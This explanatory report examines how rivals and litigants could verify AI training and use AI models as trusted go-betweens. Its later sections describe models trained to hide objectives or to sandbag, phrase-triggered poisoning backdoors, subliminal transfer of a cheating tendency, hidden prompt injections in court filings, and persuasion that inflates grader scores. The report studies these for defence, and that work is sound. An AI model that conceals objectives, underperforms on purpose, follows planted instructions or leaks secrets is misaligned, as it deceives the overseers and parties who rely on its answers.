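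The model's fingerprint has to take little enough computation to run every time. The program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers to get a much smaller set, then hashes that. Liu and Sharma prove that anyone cheating would have to alter many weights at once to leave this smaller set unchanged. Such a widespread change is easier to catch in other ways. An inspector can also use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data.

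The recording added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory for a model with 2 billion weights, which is far smaller than leading models. Repeating 1% of the updates usually catches widespread cheating but usually misses rare cheating. If a trainer falsified 300 updates, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them was repeated. With 10 falsified updates, that chance would be about 90%.

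The main weakness for rival states is that the recording program runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program, copy its code or change it without spoiling the record. The code is scrambled to protect it, which may be enough for their main purpose of letting researchers check each other's published results, but an intelligence agency could spend years unscrambling it. The inspector also needs a copy of the model from before training began. This is easy to arrange if the weights start out random, but not if the state is improving a secret model that it already has.

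### If no chip is acceptable to both

TEEs and shared data centres need chips that both sides accept, and there is no good precedent for this. In decades of nuclear arms control, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both trusted. AI chips are much harder to check than warhead instruments. Harack and colleagues call them some of the most complex objects people have ever made, and say nobody can check the entire structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Kowitt and colleagues avoided this difficulty by building their instrument from 500 ordinary parts, but nobody can run a large language model on those parts.

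The two states could control what goes in and out of the building instead of trusting the computers inside it. A glass splitter on a fibre-optic cable can send an identical copy of every outgoing signal to a computer supplied by the inspector. The splitter has no electronics in which to hide a switch. The inspector's computer hashes each output and is allowed to send out only the hashes. The host can compute the same hashes, so it can check every message before passing it on to make sure that no secrets are leaving.

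The inspector later names some of the outputs, and the host brings the matching inputs and model to a sealed room. Each state reruns the work there on its own computer, so neither has to trust the other's chips. If the results differ, both find out. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the outputs broke the rules.

This reply is convincing for a model that answers questions, although the idea is still at an early stage. It works less well for training, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data, most of which never leaves the building. Rerunning a segment of training could also take up a large part of the data centre. The host must still accept that its rival's computer will read everything that goes out, with only the check on that computer's messages to prevent a leak.

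Slow connections between the chips are a simpler precaution against secret training. Scher and Thiergart would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer questions in text, which takes little bandwidth, but a large training run would be impractical. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code. The limit would show only that the groups weren't training a large model together, not which model was running. It might also rule out work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat it.

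### Who would do the inspecting

Past treaties give some idea of which inspectors states will admit. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) reports on an analysis of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, based on arms control data from Uppsala University. In treaties between two parties, the states inspect each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, inspectors come from an international institution 47.4% of the time. Two states can manage visits to each other, but hundreds of such visits would be hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

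An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore probably rely on their own inspectors. This arrangement suits a data centre guarded jointly by the two states better than one run by an outside agency. Institutional inspectors have used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report automatically, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new institution that would use continuous monitoring backed by visits.

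These figures show what states have agreed to, but not which measures caught cheats. The three researchers also see several limits to the comparison. A nerve agent such as sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector at an international agency earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer at a leading AI company. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision.

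### Companies and outside testers

An AI company and an outside organisation that tests its models also have secrets to keep from each other. The company wants to protect its weights, and the tester wants to protect its questions, because a company that knew them could train the model to pass. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a TEE, with code that the company and the tester have both approved. The TEE would also attest to the model's hash, which the tester could compare with the hash of the model that customers later receive.

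Such a comparison covers only the machines that report a hash. If the company serves its customers from 10,000 chips and the tester receives attestations from 100 of them, the company could run a different model on the rest. The tester would need to get attestations from every machine or choose the 100 at random and without warning.

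## Could an AI model act as the go-between for parties with secrets?

Two opponents could also use an AI model as a go-between, running it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The model would read confidential material from both and release only the kind of answer they agreed on beforehand. A special master could also read both sides' files but would remember them, whereas the operator can erase everything the model has read. Game theorists have proved that a reliable go-between can help opponents, and researchers have tested parts of an AI version in laboratories. Using one in a real dispute or sale still appears to be only a proposal.

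### What a mediator adds

Suppose the bottler and the pump maker have settled their lawsuit, and each holds test data that would help the other prevent leaks. If both share, each gains 3. If neither shares, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gains 0 and the other gains 5. Each company does better by withholding, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other shares and 1 instead of 0 if the other withholds. So both withhold and gain 1 each, when they could have gained 3 each by sharing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

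Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied what changes when players can hand their decision to a mediator. They define a mediator as "a reliable entity" that acts for anyone who asks it to, in a way fixed in advance, but can't force anyone to use it. Suppose the mediator shares both companies' data if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, the mediator withholds that company's data. The bottler's gains are then:

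| The bottler's choice | Pump maker delegates | Pump maker shares directly | Pump maker withholds directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Share directly | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Withhold directly | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If the pump maker delegates, the bottler does best by delegating too, and vice versa. Delegating is therefore an equilibrium, because once both have delegated, neither can gain by changing its choice. It is also a safe choice, since its payoff in every column is at least as high as that of the alternatives.

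The mediator doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. If the pump maker withholds, the bottler gets 1 whether it delegates or withholds, so both companies could keep withholding. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that mediation can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, but that in dilemmas like this one, universal refusal to cooperate remains an equilibrium too.

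The proof also assumes that the mediator is reliable, which is what the two companies would most want to know. Suppose the bottler fears that the mediator secretly favours the pump maker and, with probability q, will give it the bottler's data and return nothing. If the pump maker delegates, the bottler can expect 3 × (1 − q) from delegating, which beats the 1 it gets from withholding as long as q is below two-thirds. But if the pump maker withholds, the bottler can now expect only 1 − q from delegating, so even a slight doubt means that delegating is no longer always safe.

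Opponents could try to do without a mediator. *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, describes an idea Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. The bottler could submit one that shares its data if the pump maker's program is identical and otherwise withholds it. If the pump maker submits the same program, both share, and neither can gain by switching programs. But each company would still need to know that the program it read is the one that will run.

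The mediator in these examples has a simple job. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a further result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, that a mediator never needs players to tell it anything except whether they are joining. Such a mediator can make its choice without knowing any secrets, but a go-between that must judge whether an email is relevant or an invention works has to read them.

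Tewolde and colleagues also tested whether AI agents would use a mediator. They had six language models play four dilemmas, each told to maximise its own points. Without help, the models achieved about 7% of the possible gain from cooperating. In the mediated version, each model proposed a rule for the mediator, the models voted, and the winning rule applied. The models then achieved about 70% of the possible gain. With contracts, in which players promise each other payments that depend on what they do, they achieved 80%.

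With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash each scored about 86%, while the older GPT-4o scored 24%, partly because it often failed to delegate. The experiment's software always applied the winning rule faithfully, so the results show that capable models can use a reliable mediator, but not how they would act if they doubted the mediator.

### A model that both sides agree on

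*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google, proposes using a language model as the go-between, in a design called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The two sides agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. For example, if two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other their wealth, each enters the amount, and the model may answer only "first" or "second".

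The model must keep no memory of what it reads, so nothing can leak into a later conversation. The environment must restrict where information can go and let both sides check that it is running the agreed model and prompt. The model must also be good enough at the task.

In one of their examples, research groups want to avoid duplicating each other's work without revealing their plans. Each group would submit an encrypted list of its current projects. Models inside the environment would compare the lists and release a single yes or no.

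Existing cryptography can solve the millionaires' problem. Multi-party computation lets people calculate a result from private numbers without showing them to anyone. But they first have to express the question as a circuit of simple logical steps, which is easy for "which number is larger?" and impractical for "are these two groups pursuing the same idea?". They could put a whole language model into the circuit, but it would run very slowly. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. That might be tolerable for a one-word answer, but if the model first wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the groups would wait about three and a half days. The paper also cites tests in which running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) slowed it by less than 7%.

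Restricting the output to yes or no limits what one question can reveal, but a dishonest group could ask many. Suppose its rival has one project, which is on one of 1,000 possible topics. The group submits a false list containing half the topics, uses the answer to rule out half of them, and repeats this with the topics that remain. Ten answers are enough to identify the topic. A model without memory can't detect this pattern, so the environment would need a separate counter to limit the number of questions.

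Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their design offers weaker guarantees than cryptography. A cryptographic proof rests on a precise mathematical statement, but human language is too imprecise to define exactly what the correct answer is. They also say that both sides would usually need an open model, whose weights anyone can download, to verify everything that runs in the environment. Either side could then test different wordings on its own copy beforehand until it found one that produced the answer it wanted.

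They also acknowledge practical problems. There is no standard for who should run the environment. The AI chips available in January 2025 didn't fully protect data in their own memory or guarantee that the model kept nothing, so an operator might have to switch the machine off and on between cases. As with TEEs in general, signals such as timing could also leak secrets.

One test of whether models were good enough for this role asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to check whether any two connected points in a network had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time, although models more often wrote a correct program for the same check. The model is now old, so its score is weak evidence of what today's models can do. It still makes sense to let an ordinary program handle the exact parts of a task, because both sides can read a short program and see what it does.

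### The first working version

Duddu and He built and tested a system based on this idea. They ran three small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, inside a TEE on an Nvidia H100 chip. In one task, somebody supplied a private document and others asked private questions about it. The system had to answer correctly without revealing details the owner wanted to protect.

A cleverly worded question could make a model repeat a protected detail in its answer, even when the model ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Two of the three models did this every time they were asked a hostile question, and the third did so 57% of the time.

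As defences, the researchers trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. Leaks, including paraphrased secrets, then fell to 1% to 3% of answers to hostile questions. The models answered ordinary questions about the documents nearly as accurately as before, but their scores on general-knowledge tests fell by up to 5.3 percentage points. An answer that had taken two or three seconds took about 11 with the check, and about 40 if it needed rewriting.

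A 3% leak rate is low for a single question, but the risk accumulates over a long dispute. If the bottler asked 100 hostile questions, each with an independent 3% chance of exposing something, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%.

The true leak rate could also be higher, because software picked out the details to protect, such as names, places, dates and phone numbers. The defences didn't protect any detail the software missed, and the researchers didn't count that detail if it leaked. The pump maker would worry more about an unusual valve shape than about a phone number, and nobody has tested whether the system would protect the valve shape.

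The system would still be useful in discovery. The bottler could ask whether any engineer had joked about leaks without revealing to the pump maker what it was looking for. It would receive an answer but not the irrelevant emails the model read to find it. A neutral expert could do the same with test questions, but would have to see both companies' secrets.

Keeping the search private would make it slow. If the system opened only the emails that seemed relevant, someone watching the computer could guess which ones mattered, so Duddu and He had it read every record in a fixed order. This cut an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 63% to 5%. At about two seconds per record, one chip would need about three weeks to search a million emails. They consider more than 100,000 records prohibitive, although the system can answer several questions in one pass. A document review has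 to read the whole collection anyway, so the fixed order would slow it less than it would slow an ordinary search.

### Selling an invention without giving it away

A go-between can also help when revealing a secret would destroy its value. Suppose an inventor has designed a seal that would save the pump maker $1 million. The pump maker won't pay before seeing the design, but after seeing it, the company can copy the seal without paying. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Patents and confidentiality agreements help, but the inventor has to discover the copying and prove it in court.

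Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose a solution that works like this:

1. The inventor gives the design to an AI agent, and the pump maker gives another agent a maximum budget. Both agents run inside a TEE.
2. The inventor's agent shows the design to the pump maker's agent, and the two bargain over the price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the design and the payment at the same moment.
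4. If either refuses, the TEE deletes everything, and the pump maker never sees the design.

The TEE keeps the design secret and enforces the exchange, while the agents assess what the design is worth. The mathematical model assumes that the two sides split the gain from the deal equally. Suppose the seal is worth $1 million with the deal, and the inventor could make $400,000 from it without the pump maker. The deal then creates an extra $600,000, and each side gets half of that, so the inventor receives $700,000 and the pump maker keeps $300,000. In general, the inventor's share of the value is (1 + a) ÷ 2, where a is the fraction the inventor could earn alone.

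Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the TEE is secure and the agents serve their owners faithfully, the inventor reveals everything and the sale goes through at this price. Without the TEE, the inventor reveals nothing and there is no sale. Their rules seem to allow a second equilibrium, although they call full disclosure the only one. If the pump maker refuses to use the TEE, the inventor gains nothing by agreeing to use it, so mutual refusal is stable. The same was true of the two companies that could both ignore their mediator.

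The pump maker's agent needs to see the whole design because a proof about one feature can mislead. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift, and gets an elephant. Proving that something is possible can also help a rival who had doubted it.

#### If the TEE can fail

No TEE is perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues would split the secret among several providers. In their example there are five, and any three could combine their pieces to steal it. The providers stay honest if the expected penalty is greater than the expected gain from stealing. With a 4.4% chance of getting caught and a penalty of $7.5 billion for each provider, the secret is safe if it is worth less than about $1 billion. An inventor with a more valuable secret would reveal only part of it, which is still better for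 both sides than revealing nothing.

The billion-dollar limit depends on rough guesses. One is that three conspirators are much easier to catch than three providers acting separately. If each provider were no easier to catch in a group than alone, the same formula would give a limit of about $340 million, or about $38 million with a single provider. The penalty is an estimate of the business a provider would lose after a scandal. This might deter a cloud company, but an intelligence agency that broke into the machines would have no customers to lose.

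#### If the agents make mistakes

An agent might also offer the wrong price. If the pump maker's agent offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses and the sale fails. If it offers too much, the budget limits the loss. In one example where the inventor is due 60% of the value, a buyer without a budget limit can expect to lose money once errors reach 40% of the value of the best possible invention. With a limit, the buyer can tolerate errors of up to 60%.

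The system is less robust than these figures suggest. In this model, errors fall equally often above and below the right price, and the inventor's agent rejects every offer below it, so half the possible sales would fail. Stephenson and colleagues admit that larger errors might occur with more complicated inventions. They also treat errors as random, but an opponent could try to cause them, for example by writing a description that leads the buyer's agent to overvalue the design.

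### Can an agent tell whether it is safe to talk?

The inventor's agent should reveal the design only in a secure environment. But a language model can't inspect the machine it runs on, so it can judge security only from the text it receives. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models responded to different evidence of security. Each model played an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked it for the full technical details of an invention.

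The experiment used ten inventions and four situations, and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total. The agent learned whether there was a TEE. In two of the situations, it also had to call a tool that reported whether the TEE had passed a security check. Another model then scored how much of the invention the agent's reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Model | Told there is no TEE | Told there is a TEE | Told there is a TEE, check passes | Told there is a TEE, check fails |
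|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Average of all ten | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had with the claim alone, and three revealed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety.

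Some models weren't cautious enough even when the danger was clear. GPT-5.2 revealed more than half of the invention after being told that its messages might leak, and 44% after the check failed, so an inventor who relied on its judgement could lose the invention.

Low disclosure after a passed check is harder to interpret. None of the runs used a TEE, and the passed check was only a line of text that Bottazzi and Park had written, so an agent would have been right to doubt it. The prompt also told agents to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. The experiment measured only their first reply, and a good negotiator might have revealed more later.

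The inventor could have an ordinary program, rather than the model, verify the chip's signature and give the agent the design only if the signature is valid. The inventor could then order the agent to reveal everything, but would still depend on it to bargain well.

Bottazzi and Park began this work after a disappointing earlier test. They had AI agents play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and let some of them negotiate under NDAI rules, which kept a secret plan secret if the players failed to agree. They expected more and stronger alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones and exchanged fewer messages. Bottazzi and Park suspect the agents didn't realise they were protected.

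### Agents without a shared go-between

The two companies could instead keep their own agents and check each other's. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) describe a system in which each organisation certifies the model, tools and prompt its agent should use. When the agent contacts another organisation, that organisation checks whether the agent still matches its certificate.

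They simulated eight organisations and tested 14 kinds of attack between two of them. The checks raised the share of attacks that failed from 43% to 84%. They blocked every attempt to secretly replace an agent's model, which nothing had prevented without them. But everything ran inside one program, without the signed hardware reports that real opponents would need. Each organisation also approves its own agent, so the pump maker could approve one it had instructed to mislead the bottler. With a shared go-between, the bottler would have a say in the instructions.

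Accurate information about an opponent may not help AI agents if they don't act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted one another. They identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but this alone didn't lead to significantly more agreements. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

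## What can disclosure and testing miss?

The safeguards described so far work best against honest mistakes. A party with a motive to bias the system will look for faults that these safeguards miss. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) examines TAR from that party's point of view, as security researchers attack a computer system to find its weak points before criminals do.

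### Six weaknesses in TAR

Some of the abuses they describe would require deliberate cheating, which US courts can already punish. Others resemble the sharp practice that has always been tolerated in discovery.

| Weakness | Consequence | Do existing rules punish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted training examples | The software passes over one kind of document | Yes, if deliberate |
| Documents that mislead the software | It misjudges those documents | Yes, if deliberate, but perhaps not if the cause is sloppy processing |
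| One model for several requests | A large topic drowns out a small one | Usually not |
| Stopping too early | Some groups of documents stay unfound | Usually not |
| Overall scores only | A good average hides a bad result for one group | Not unless the party misrepresents its search |
| Experience from earlier lawsuits | A company knows which software misses what | No |

Overall scores matter most to an opponent, who often receives nothing else. Suppose the bottler asks for documents about prices and about leaks, and the pump maker has 900 responsive documents on prices and 100 on leaks. The software finds 770 of the documents on prices and 10 of those on leaks. Recall is 780 out of 1,000, or 78%, which is consistent with an adequate review under the Broiler Chicken protocol. But the software missed 90% of the documents on leaks. Guha and colleagues want parties to measure such groups separately.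 That takes a bigger sample, because a sample with 100 responsive documents would include only about ten on leaks.

They conclude that abuse is possible but narrower than they had expected. Sanctions should deter deliberate abuse. Attempts to hide documents tend to succeed only partly, because the other side can question witnesses and run its own searches, which is how Broadcom exposed discovery abuse by Qualcomm. A careful protocol can also block the easiest methods of abuse, for example by choosing the seed set at random and removing duplicate documents.

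Deterrence looks like the weakest of these arguments, because a party that doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to fear a penalty. Guha and colleagues themselves say that sanctions remain rare, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure whether a party has complied.

The proposed remedies rely more on better measurement than on opening up the whole process. Lawyers would negotiate a full set of performance measures, judges would examine disputed searches in private more often, and a working group would eventually build public collections of documents for testing TAR software. The most realistic collection the researchers could find dated from 2008 to 2010 and used documents from tobacco lawsuits. A company with many past lawsuits has far better test material. Its opponent can at least ask whether the company has changed its usual settings for this case, and why.

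### Searching a model for a hidden objective

With a language model, the fault may lie in training done long before the lawsuit. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether outsiders could find such a fault. Their model's objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and they had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

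A second experiment was less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team searched ten models for any that deliberately did badly on tests, but couldn't identify them just by questioning the models. One team and ten models are too few to show how often such a search would succeed.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit the behaviour when asked. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a treaty partner would fear. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary questioning, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58%. For the models that were hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

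Real auditors might do worse, since this investigator was told that each model had a planted behaviour and was allowed ten guesses. They might do better, since the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models outperform.

False alarms would be a serious problem between opponents. One tool meant to make the models more honest often led them to admit faults they didn't have, and it reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. A state that got such an admission from its rival's model might take it as proof of cheating.

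Tools that read the models' internal activity never beat the best questioning tools. Some of the questions worked because they drew out text that resembled the model's training data. An auditor who had that data could read it directly, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access to training data is "highly limited". AI companies have some reason for caution, because even the ability to question a model can help outsiders copy it or extract its training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that auditors with more data and computing power could carry out some important audits without deeper access to the model.

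In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model to sort things into categories can plant a flaw that no practical amount of testing the model's answers will reveal.

### Training data that looks harmless

Even with full access to the training data, an inspector may miss the harmful part because it can be tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in documents designed to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with about 250 at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

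For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all documents were the same length, an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing a planted one. Testing the finished model would probably miss the fault too, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

Gibberish is easy to produce and notice. A planted preference for one litigant would have to be subtler, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents it would take to plant one. However, the team found a similar pattern when it planted other behaviours, including compliance with harmful requests the model would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the planted behaviours.

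Training data can also pass on a trait without containing anything a reader would object to. Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a fondness for some animal, had it write number sequences, and trained a "student" model on those. They reported in 2025 that the student acquired the same fondness. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that this happened as long as both models had started as the same base model. A base model has learned from a large body of text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

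Work from 2026 both weakens and extends this finding. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and it usually disappeared when they changed the student's standing instructions. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect by retraining a whole model, though a very small one.

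Tang and colleagues also found that traits can pass between different models, but much more weakly. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different designs, 14% of students did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two other model families.

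Traits that matter more to a litigant than animal preferences can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model had a hidden tendency to cheat at a game. Students trained only on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58% of rounds, compared with 11% for the untrained model.

The bottler and the pump maker should therefore ask where the training data came from as well as what it contains. If a vendor trained the review model on text written by a model that the pump maker supplied, the bottler couldn't rule out a problem with the review model by reading that text. The risk is greatest when the two models share a base model.

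### A model built by one side or its ally

A company can bias a model by teaching it what a good answer looks like, without planting anything in it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and finished versions of seven models from the United States, France and China. They described incidents between two countries to the models, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles, so that a model couldn't appear biased just because it sided with the defender.

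Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. In six of the seven, the finished version had moved in the direction one would expect from its maker's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from roughly even to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1. Against the United States, the odds were about 77 to 1.

An ally's model isn't neutral either. The French model, Mistral, moved away from China, as did both American models. If the United States and China had to agree on a model, China would have reason to object to a French one.

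The evidence is stronger on what a maker can do than on what makers usually do. All seven models were small, and a split of at least six to one would happen by chance about one time in eight. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and one moved the other way.

Bladon and Bent also found that Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French, but the comparison is shaky because Mistral rarely gave one of the permitted answers in English. States should still test a shared model in both of their languages, since a bias may appear in only one.

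Telling the model to be fair is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked models about historical events that countries remember differently. The models favoured particular countries' accounts, and simple instructions against bias had little effect. It would be better to run each case twice, with the countries' names exchanged, and check whether the answer followed the facts or the names. This test would work less well in a real treaty dispute, where the details would often reveal which country was which.

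### Submissions aimed at the model

What one side submits can sway even a model that was fair when both sides approved it. In August 2026, SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* reported that a plaintiff had put instructions for any AI that might read a court filing where a person was unlikely to notice them. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and barred the man from filing electronically. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… joke's on you* names the judge as Walter Spader Jr of Connecticut and describes the case as apparently the first of its kind.

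In Brazil, a court's own AI caught a similar attempt, and the lawyers were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Courts can't count on their AI to do this, because in lawyers' own tests some models quickly noticed such instructions and others didn't, according to Techdirt.

An opponent is well placed to find hidden instructions in an arbitration or court filing, because it receives the same file that the model will read. In discovery, it usually can't find them, because it never sees the documents that the model rejects.

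Open persuasion is harder to forbid. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested models that marked solutions to problems, and found that persuasive language often raised the marks of flawed solutions without any change in substance. Every model tested was vulnerable, and combining several kinds of persuasion strengthened the effect.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a legal decision-maker should respond to good arguments but not simply favour the better advocate. They propose measuring this with cases that divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Ireland. The model gets the same facts each time, but the skill of the advocate on each side varies. If the winner changes whenever the advocates swap sides, the advocates' skill is deciding the case. The bottler and the pump maker could run the same test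 on a model before they agree to use it.

### Comparing several models

If each company distrusts the other's model, they could run both and look at the cases where the answers differ. This is a good defence against a fault that only one model has. A secret loyalty to the pump maker, for example, should produce disagreements with the bottler's model. Comparing answers doesn't help when both models make the same mistake, which happens often.

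Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

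Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel contains:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models came from seven families and had a correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

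The companies might hope to avoid this by choosing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why that may help only a little. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims:

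| Correlation between errors | False claims that both models accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 20% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, by reading the models' internal activity. Mixed pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than a more different one.

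Choosing models for their diversity can still help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, and some were below one. On the benchmark with the largest reduction, the diverse panels also left more questions unanswered, which is acceptable if a person can answer them instead.

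For opponents, where the models come from matters more than how many there are. China would gain nothing from a panel of the American and French models that Bladon and Bent tested, because all three leaned the same way. Companies train their models on much of the same public web, so planted documents could reach several at once. The same submission may also sway two models.

### Retraining by a neutral

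A neutral could instead retrain the model, as Walgreens, itself a party to the dispute, did with its opponents' TAR software. With a language model, the neutral would start from a base model and train it to act as an assistant. This should remove most of the national bias that Bladon and Bent found, since that bias appeared during assistant training. It would also leave out any loyalty that a company had added at that stage.

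Clean training by a neutral party wouldn't reliably remove a fault in the base model. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, clean training weakened a planted behaviour only gradually. A neutral party who didn't know what behaviour to look for couldn't tell when it was gone. Starting from a base model that neither side built would reduce the risk.

The neutral should also avoid using one side's model to write the new training material, although this is a common way to save money. The research on number sequences suggests that doing so could bring back the trait the neutral was trying to remove. Using a different base model would make that less likely, but the evidence from Tang and colleagues suggests it could still happen.

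Retraining also gives the neutral a lot of power. The companies would rely on the neutral's idea of a good answer instead of a vendor's, so they would want to approve the training examples beforehand.

### Narrow questions with checkable answers

The companies can limit the damage from any of these faults by asking the model narrow factual questions. Bias and persuasion have much more room to affect the answer to "Who was to blame for the leaks?" than the answer to "Does this email mention a leak before March 2024?", which a person can check in seconds. Suttle and Lillis cite earlier findings that models are easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on matters of fact.

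With narrow questions, the companies can also find some errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true. If a model accepts both "the warning came before the sale" and "the warning came after the sale", it is wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error that the companies would miss if they only checked whether the models agreed.

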